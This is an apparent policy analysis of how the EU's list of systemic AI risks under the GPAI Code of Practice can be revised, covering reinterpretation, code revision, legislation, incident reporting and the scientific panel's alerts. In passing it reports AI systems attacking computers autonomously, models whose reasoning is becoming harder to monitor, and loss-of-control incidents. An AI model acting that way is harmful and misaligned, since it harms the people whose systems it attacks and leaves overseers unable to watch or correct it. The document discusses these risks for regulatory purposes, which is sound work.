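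A company can also keep a category but make its threshold harder to reach, as Anthropic arguably did with new biological weapons in May 2026. In July it clarified its threshold for automated research so that a model doesn't cross it if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration and has been difficult to define. This explanation is plausible, and Anthropic published it with the change, but the company was setting a threshold for its own models.

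Companies should be free to add risks and improve their tests, but a legal minimum should limit what they can remove. For example, OpenAI could delete persuasion from its own policy, but 13 months later manipulation was back in its documents because the code required it. OpenAI set no tiers for manipulation, but the AI Office can ask it to supply them.

A company that drops a risk category the law doesn't require it to cover should publish its latest test results and say which of its criteria the risk no longer meets. One version of METR's sample policy includes a similar promise to explain, in the document published with a model, why each risk was included or excluded. OpenAI already has five criteria it could use for this.

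## How the EU list can be changed, and when it should be

The EU has not changed its four specified risks since July 2025. It could change what signatories must assess by interpreting the code differently, by revising it, or by amending the law behind it.

| Route | Who acts | On what evidence | Speed so far | Can it make a fifth risk compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | The AI Office, in discussion with signatories | Company reports, incidents, research | Weeks or months | No |
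| Revision of the code | Independent experts, with the AI Office organising the work | New technology, changed risks, experience with the rules | A year for the first version | Yes, for signatories |
| Legislation | The Commission proposes; Parliament and the Council decide | Formal reviews and political demand | Eight months for the 2026 amendment, about three years for the original Act | Yes, for every provider |

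### Reading the existing text differently

Signatories have agreed to interpret the code purposively, meaning in light of its aims. Samwald and colleagues call this "particularly important" because AI develops so fast. Since signatories must also follow AI Office guidance when they interpret the code, the Office can widen what the four risks cover in practice without amending the text.

The glossary defines "including" and its variants as introducing a minimum, not a complete list. The definition of cyber offence "includes" lowering the barriers for malicious people, so the Office could add guidance on attacks that agents start by themselves. The glossary also treats "model" as covering all the versions that together create a risk, so the Office could ask signatories to test large groups of agents for loss of control. This would act on one of the main lessons of the Hugging Face break-in.

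Interpretation alone cannot add a fifth risk to the four that the code specifies. The European Commission says in its Q&A that the code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. If the AI Office issued guidance requiring every signatory to assess risks to mental health in full, a provider could reasonably object that the drafters had listed mental health among the examples instead of the specified risks.

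The AI Office can still change the emphasis, because signatories must take account of relevant information in its public releases when they compile candidate risks. On 31 July 2026 the Commission named "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four listed risks when it described the systemic risks that providers must address, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. One phrase in a press statement is weak guidance, but if the Office published a detailed paper on discrimination for signatories to use in compiling those risks, they would find it hard to ignore.

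Much of the everyday interpretation happens in the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets the companies that have signed. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the meeting of 17 July 2026 covered two points that bear on risk:

- **Monitoring after release.** The Office explained how studying the way people actually use a model can add to the tests a provider runs beforehand.
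- **Marginal-risk clauses.** These let a company go ahead with a more capable model because competitors may be releasing unsafe ones. The Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

The code's measures on accepting risk don't mention competitors, so the second point narrows the signatories' freedom without any change to the text. Digital Magazin reports that the Office published its account on 3 August, 17 days after the meeting, and has not yet settled how to judge whether a competitor's model is less safe. The minutes of a discussion are not law, and a court could read the code differently, so Digital Magazin goes too far in describing the meeting as having real teeth. No account of a later meeting seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

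The Commission has also published a longer exercise of this kind. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the wording, context and purpose of the code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk, and turns them into a checklist. The same method would also work for the definitions of the four risks, where "significantly" and "distortion" still need explaining.

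Reinterpreting the existing list is the quickest way to change it, but also the least open. Civil society groups, academics and rightsholders helped draft the code, whereas the Taskforce consists of the AI Office and the companies it supervises. Guidance that broadens or narrows a specified risk should therefore go out for public comment first, even if that adds a month.

### Revising the code

Under Article 56(8) of the EU AI Act, the AI Office is to "encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of the codes of practice", particularly in light of emerging standards. The article sets no deadline, and it singles out new technical standards, rather than new dangers, as a reason for review.

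The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came with recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the code. The Commission now says the Office will review the code at least every two years. It may organise formal updates in response to new technology, changes in the risks, or experience applying the Act.

Two years from publication is July 2027. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that a review had begun. The first version took a year from the launch of the process to publication, and involved more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. If a review starts in July 2027 and takes as long, a fifth specified risk could not be added to the list before mid-2028.

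The Commission says it may propose a streamlined process, and it should do so before it needs one. For example, the new process could let the experts amend a single entry in the list after a six-week consultation, with the full process kept for changes to the rest of the chapter. Otherwise the Office may hesitate to fix one definition because that would reopen everything else.

A revised code would presumably bind only the companies that accept it. A signatory that objected to a fifth risk could leave and show compliance in another way, as Meta has to, which gives the largest developers some bargaining power over revisions. Under the Act, the Commission can partly address this by approving a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts with a committee of member states. Approval gives the code "general validity" across the EU, but later changes would then probably have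 to go through the same procedure, making the code slower to revise.

### Changing the law

Delegated acts are the lightest form of legislation. The European Commission adopts them under a power in the Act, and Parliament or the Council can block them. The Commission can use them to update the criteria for designating a model and, as it pointed out in 2024, to change the threshold of 10^25 operations. These powers affect which models the duties cover, but they don't let the Commission choose which risks a provider must assess.

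Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. This yearly review doesn't cover systemic risks. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

A full amendment can do everything the other routes can, and more. It could add a list of risks to Article 55 that would bind even providers that haven't signed the code. It is also the only way to fix Article 3(65), which leaves out serious harms that weaker models cause just as often.

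Legislation can be faster than drafting a code of practice. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, the Council had given its final approval by 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the changes applied from 27 July. This took four months less than the first version of the code. But the legislators had an unusual reason to hurry. The new deadlines for high-risk systems would be of little use unless the amendment passed before the old deadline of 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. A proposal to add a systemic risk would have no such deadline.

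### How evidence of a new risk should reach the AI Office

Whichever route the EU takes, someone first has to notice a gap in the list. The Code of Practice gives signatories several duties that should produce evidence of such gaps.

**Framework assessments.** Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to assess its safety framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the signatory is not following it. The measure's examples of such reasons are a change in how the signatory develops models, a serious incident or near miss involving its own or a similar model, and a material change in a model's abilities, tendencies or safeguards. The assessment must look 12 months ahead. If the signatory updates its framework, it must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving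 the update, with a log of what changed and why.

This keeps each company's framework up to date, but a company can pass every yearly assessment without asking whether the EU's list is right. The Office would have to notice that, for example, three companies had each added the same new risk.

Signatories to the code must normally update the report on each of their most capable models every six months. The report must include anything the AI Office needs to understand material changes in the "systemic risk landscape". This is the closest the code comes to directly requiring providers to report new dangers. The examples are all technical, such as a new model architecture or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. A provider could meet the requirement in full without mentioning that its users were growing dependent on AI companions.

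After release, signatories must collect evidence of how their models behave in use, from sources such as user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and public forums. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one the signatory has already found acceptable. A company can't normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. Independent evaluation is a valuable protection because an outside researcher may find a risk that the company would rather not look for. However, the measure ties monitoring to risks that the company has already identified as systemic.

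A signatory's reports on a serious incident must cover the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and any related pattern it has found, for example in data on near misses. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If five companies each reported one death following weeks of conversation with a chatbot, each might reasonably treat its own case as an exception, but the AI Office would see all five reports and could look for a pattern.

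Help Net Security describes an anonymous tool for whistleblowers with a professional connection to a provider, and a separate channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. The Office's general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a parent who thinks a model harmed their child would have to complain about the finished product instead.

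### Alerts from the scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under the EU AI Act's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its powers to investigate.

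An alert has to give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* also requires the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, so 31 of the 60 must agree. This should prevent alerts based on one expert's hunch, but a majority may be hard to get when only a few specialists understand the danger.

Alerts concern particular models, which limits their use for revising the list. The panel can issue an alert that one company's chatbot is encouraging delusions in large numbers of users, but it has to use its ordinary advice to the Office to recommend that the code include a category for mental health. An alert could still start the process of revising the list, since an investigation of one model might show that others have the same problem.

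### What these channels have produced so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a qualified alert. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, how easily models can be monitored, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

Incident reports have prompted more visible action. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details of their incidents, including how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This closely matches the code's example of less readable reasoning, so the Commission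 is either following up on what companies told it or asking for something they should already have reported.

The AI Office has also begun to pool its evidence. Uuk reports that on 16 November the Office presented a review of technological developments to the Advisory Forum, a body that represents companies and civil society. The review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Forum members then discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for future advice.

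Two of these topics, automated AI research and AI companions, concern risks that have no separate heading on the list. The review and the forum's discussion suggest where pressure for a change may come from, though neither is a proposal to change anything.

### Intimate imagery: from an open question to a ban

AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent have had three different positions in EU rules in just over two years.

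- **November 2024:** the drafters of the code asked stakeholders how the code should deal with them.
- **July 2025:** the final code named both among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for systemic risks. Each provider still decided whether its model posed one.
- **July 2026:** the Digital Omnibus added them to the Act's banned practices. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the ban covers AI systems made for producing such images, video or audio, and systems that reach the market without reasonable measures to prevent it. It also covers using a system for that purpose. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

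The subject therefore went from an open question to a legal ban without joining the compulsory list. It would have fit poorly there, because a small image generator that anyone can download may be enough to make these images, so the risk is hard to call specific to high-impact capabilities. The makers of many "nudifier" apps also have no connection with the code, but a ban on systems covers them. The ban also avoids the question of how many victims make a risk systemic, which is an inappropriate test for child abuse.

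The example in the code is still useful alongside the ban, which applies to finished products and may not cover a company that only supplies the underlying model. Such a company can remove abusive material from its training data, which an app developer can't do afterwards.

This case is an encouraging sign that the EU can respond, but it may not be typical. Almost everyone agrees that such images are wrong, and a tester can recognise them on sight. Few other candidates have those advantages. People disagree about where the harm begins in large-scale manipulation or dependence on chatbots, and an outright ban would also cover a great deal of ordinary conversation.

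### Revision clauses in three American states

California, New York and Illinois wrote their three catastrophic scenarios into statutes, so adding a fourth generally requires a new law. Under California's act, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers must also review their own frameworks at least once a year, as signatories to the EU code do.

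California and the EU both expect their measure of a powerful model to become outdated and arrange for officials to revisit it, but neither sets up an equally regular review of the risks themselves.

New York changed the RAISE Act within about three months, so a state can amend its law quickly. However, it did so only to match California's rules, not to respond to a new danger. The yearly audits in Illinois might reveal gaps in what developers assess, but legislators would still have to act on them.

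The states lack the EU's open search for unlisted risks, so they depend more on their legislators to spot risks missing from their lists. Those legislators may hesitate to pass new AI laws while the federal government is challenging existing ones. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

### The case for frequent updates

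AI changes a great deal in the two years between reviews. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow about 34-fold in two years. An expert who chose the list at the start would have based it on models very different from those on the market at the end.

Events in 2026 give this argument some support. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others. The letter describes a "seismic shift in systemic risk" during the year, citing new abilities to carry out cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems attacked European computers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in raised doubts about whether regulators can keep pace.

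However, these examples support changing the tests more than changing the list. The break-in falls under two of the four specified risks, and the new hacking abilities fall clearly under one. In Uuk's summary, the open letter asks the EU to enforce the existing rules in full and build the capacity to check providers' claims about their models, but doesn't ask for a fifth category. Tests that every new model passes with a perfect score are also a problem, but providers can already replace them under the current code.

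A better argument for revising the list is that some harms fit none of its four headings. One is dependence on AI companions. Better tests for hacking, weapons, loss of control or manipulation will not measure how many lonely users a model is leaving worse off. Another is the faster pace of AI research, even under full human supervision. Only a revision can settle whether every signatory should have to look for these harms.

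The Commission's own advisers, the European Group on Ethics and the chief scientific advisors, also argue that regulation should evolve with the technology. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), they argue that traditional safeguards no longer suffice. They recommend learning from failures and near misses, but warn against compromising existing legislation, which is one of the main worries about reopening the code.

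### The case for leaving the list alone

Companies plan tests and hire specialists long before they release a model. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, defending the Act as a "durable framework" that "gives innovators legal certainty". A provider that spends eight months building a team to test for manipulation needs some confidence that the category will still exist in roughly the same form when the team is ready.

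Stable headings also make results easier to compare. If the Office moved automated AI research in and out of loss of control every year, a fall in the reported risk might only mean that the definition had narrowed.

A new compulsory risk would also add work. If five signatories each release four frontier models a year, it could mean up to 20 more full assessments annually. That may be worthwhile for a grave danger, but some of the work would fall to the same small pool of experts who test for biological weapons. The AI Office also has limited capacity. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. If the office is struggling to check compliance with four risks, it may protect people better by doing that well than by spending a year negotiating a fifth. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that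 the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

Political pressure is perhaps the most serious concern, because a process that can add a risk can also remove one. The Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules "amidst increasing pressure from business and lobby groups" (Mondaq, *Winter AI Wrap*), and the final amendment postponed them by 12 to 16 months. In the same period, the US president was threatening the EU over its digital rules. Reopening the list to add mental health would probably also bring proposals to remove loss of control or manipulation. Hugging Face proposed removing both in 2025.

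The amendment that delayed some rules also banned abusive imagery, so this objection isn't decisive. But it is a reason to revise the list on a known timetable, using published criteria, so that dropping a risk requires evidence just as adding one does.

### Fixed headings and changing tests

The drafters tried to get the benefits of both approaches by fixing broad categories and letting the methods change. Signatories must use tests that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. As research advances, the duty becomes more demanding without anyone amending the code. For example, the heading "cyber offence" can stay the same while testers move from small puzzles to simulated networks, then to networks with human defenders.

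This approach works well for cyber offence and CBRN risks, where people broadly agree on the harm but disagree about how to measure it. It gives companies stable categories and lets the Office respond quickly through guidance. It also has two drawbacks that the drafters could not avoid.

Changing the tests makes results harder to compare, even if the list's headings stay the same. If a provider reports 90% on last year's test and 40% on this year's harder one, nobody can tell from those numbers whether its model became more dangerous. Providers can fix this by running both tests on the same model at least once before dropping the old one. The AI Office could ask for this in guidance, and it would take little extra work, since the old test already exists.

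Second, broad headings shift some of the uncertainty from which risks are listed to what companies will be expected to test. A company may know that manipulation will be on the list in 2028 but not what tests the Office will then expect. Companies can manage that uncertainty if guidance comes early enough. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen mentioned advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow, which is the right kind of help.

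Changing the tests cannot cover a harm that falls outside every heading on the list. Making the headings even broader would not solve this, because a category such as "risks to society" would include almost anything and so give testers almost no guidance. The list itself has to change to cover such harms, and the Office should state in advance what would lead it to propose a change.

The reports the EU regulator already receives suggest two workable triggers for changing the list. One is agreement among signatories. If four of the five leading developers independently identify harm to mental health as a systemic risk from their models, making its assessment compulsory would add little work for those four and would require the fifth to assess it too. The other is repeated serious incidents of the same kind, involving a risk that no signatory has on its list. These would be stronger grounds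 for a change, because they would mean that the open search for risks had failed.

On present evidence, mental health should be on the agenda for the 2027 review. It may not yet qualify for the compulsory list, because nobody knows how common the harm is or whether the most advanced models make it worse. Before the review, the AI Office can find out by asking signatories with many users to test their new and old models and report the results in the same format.
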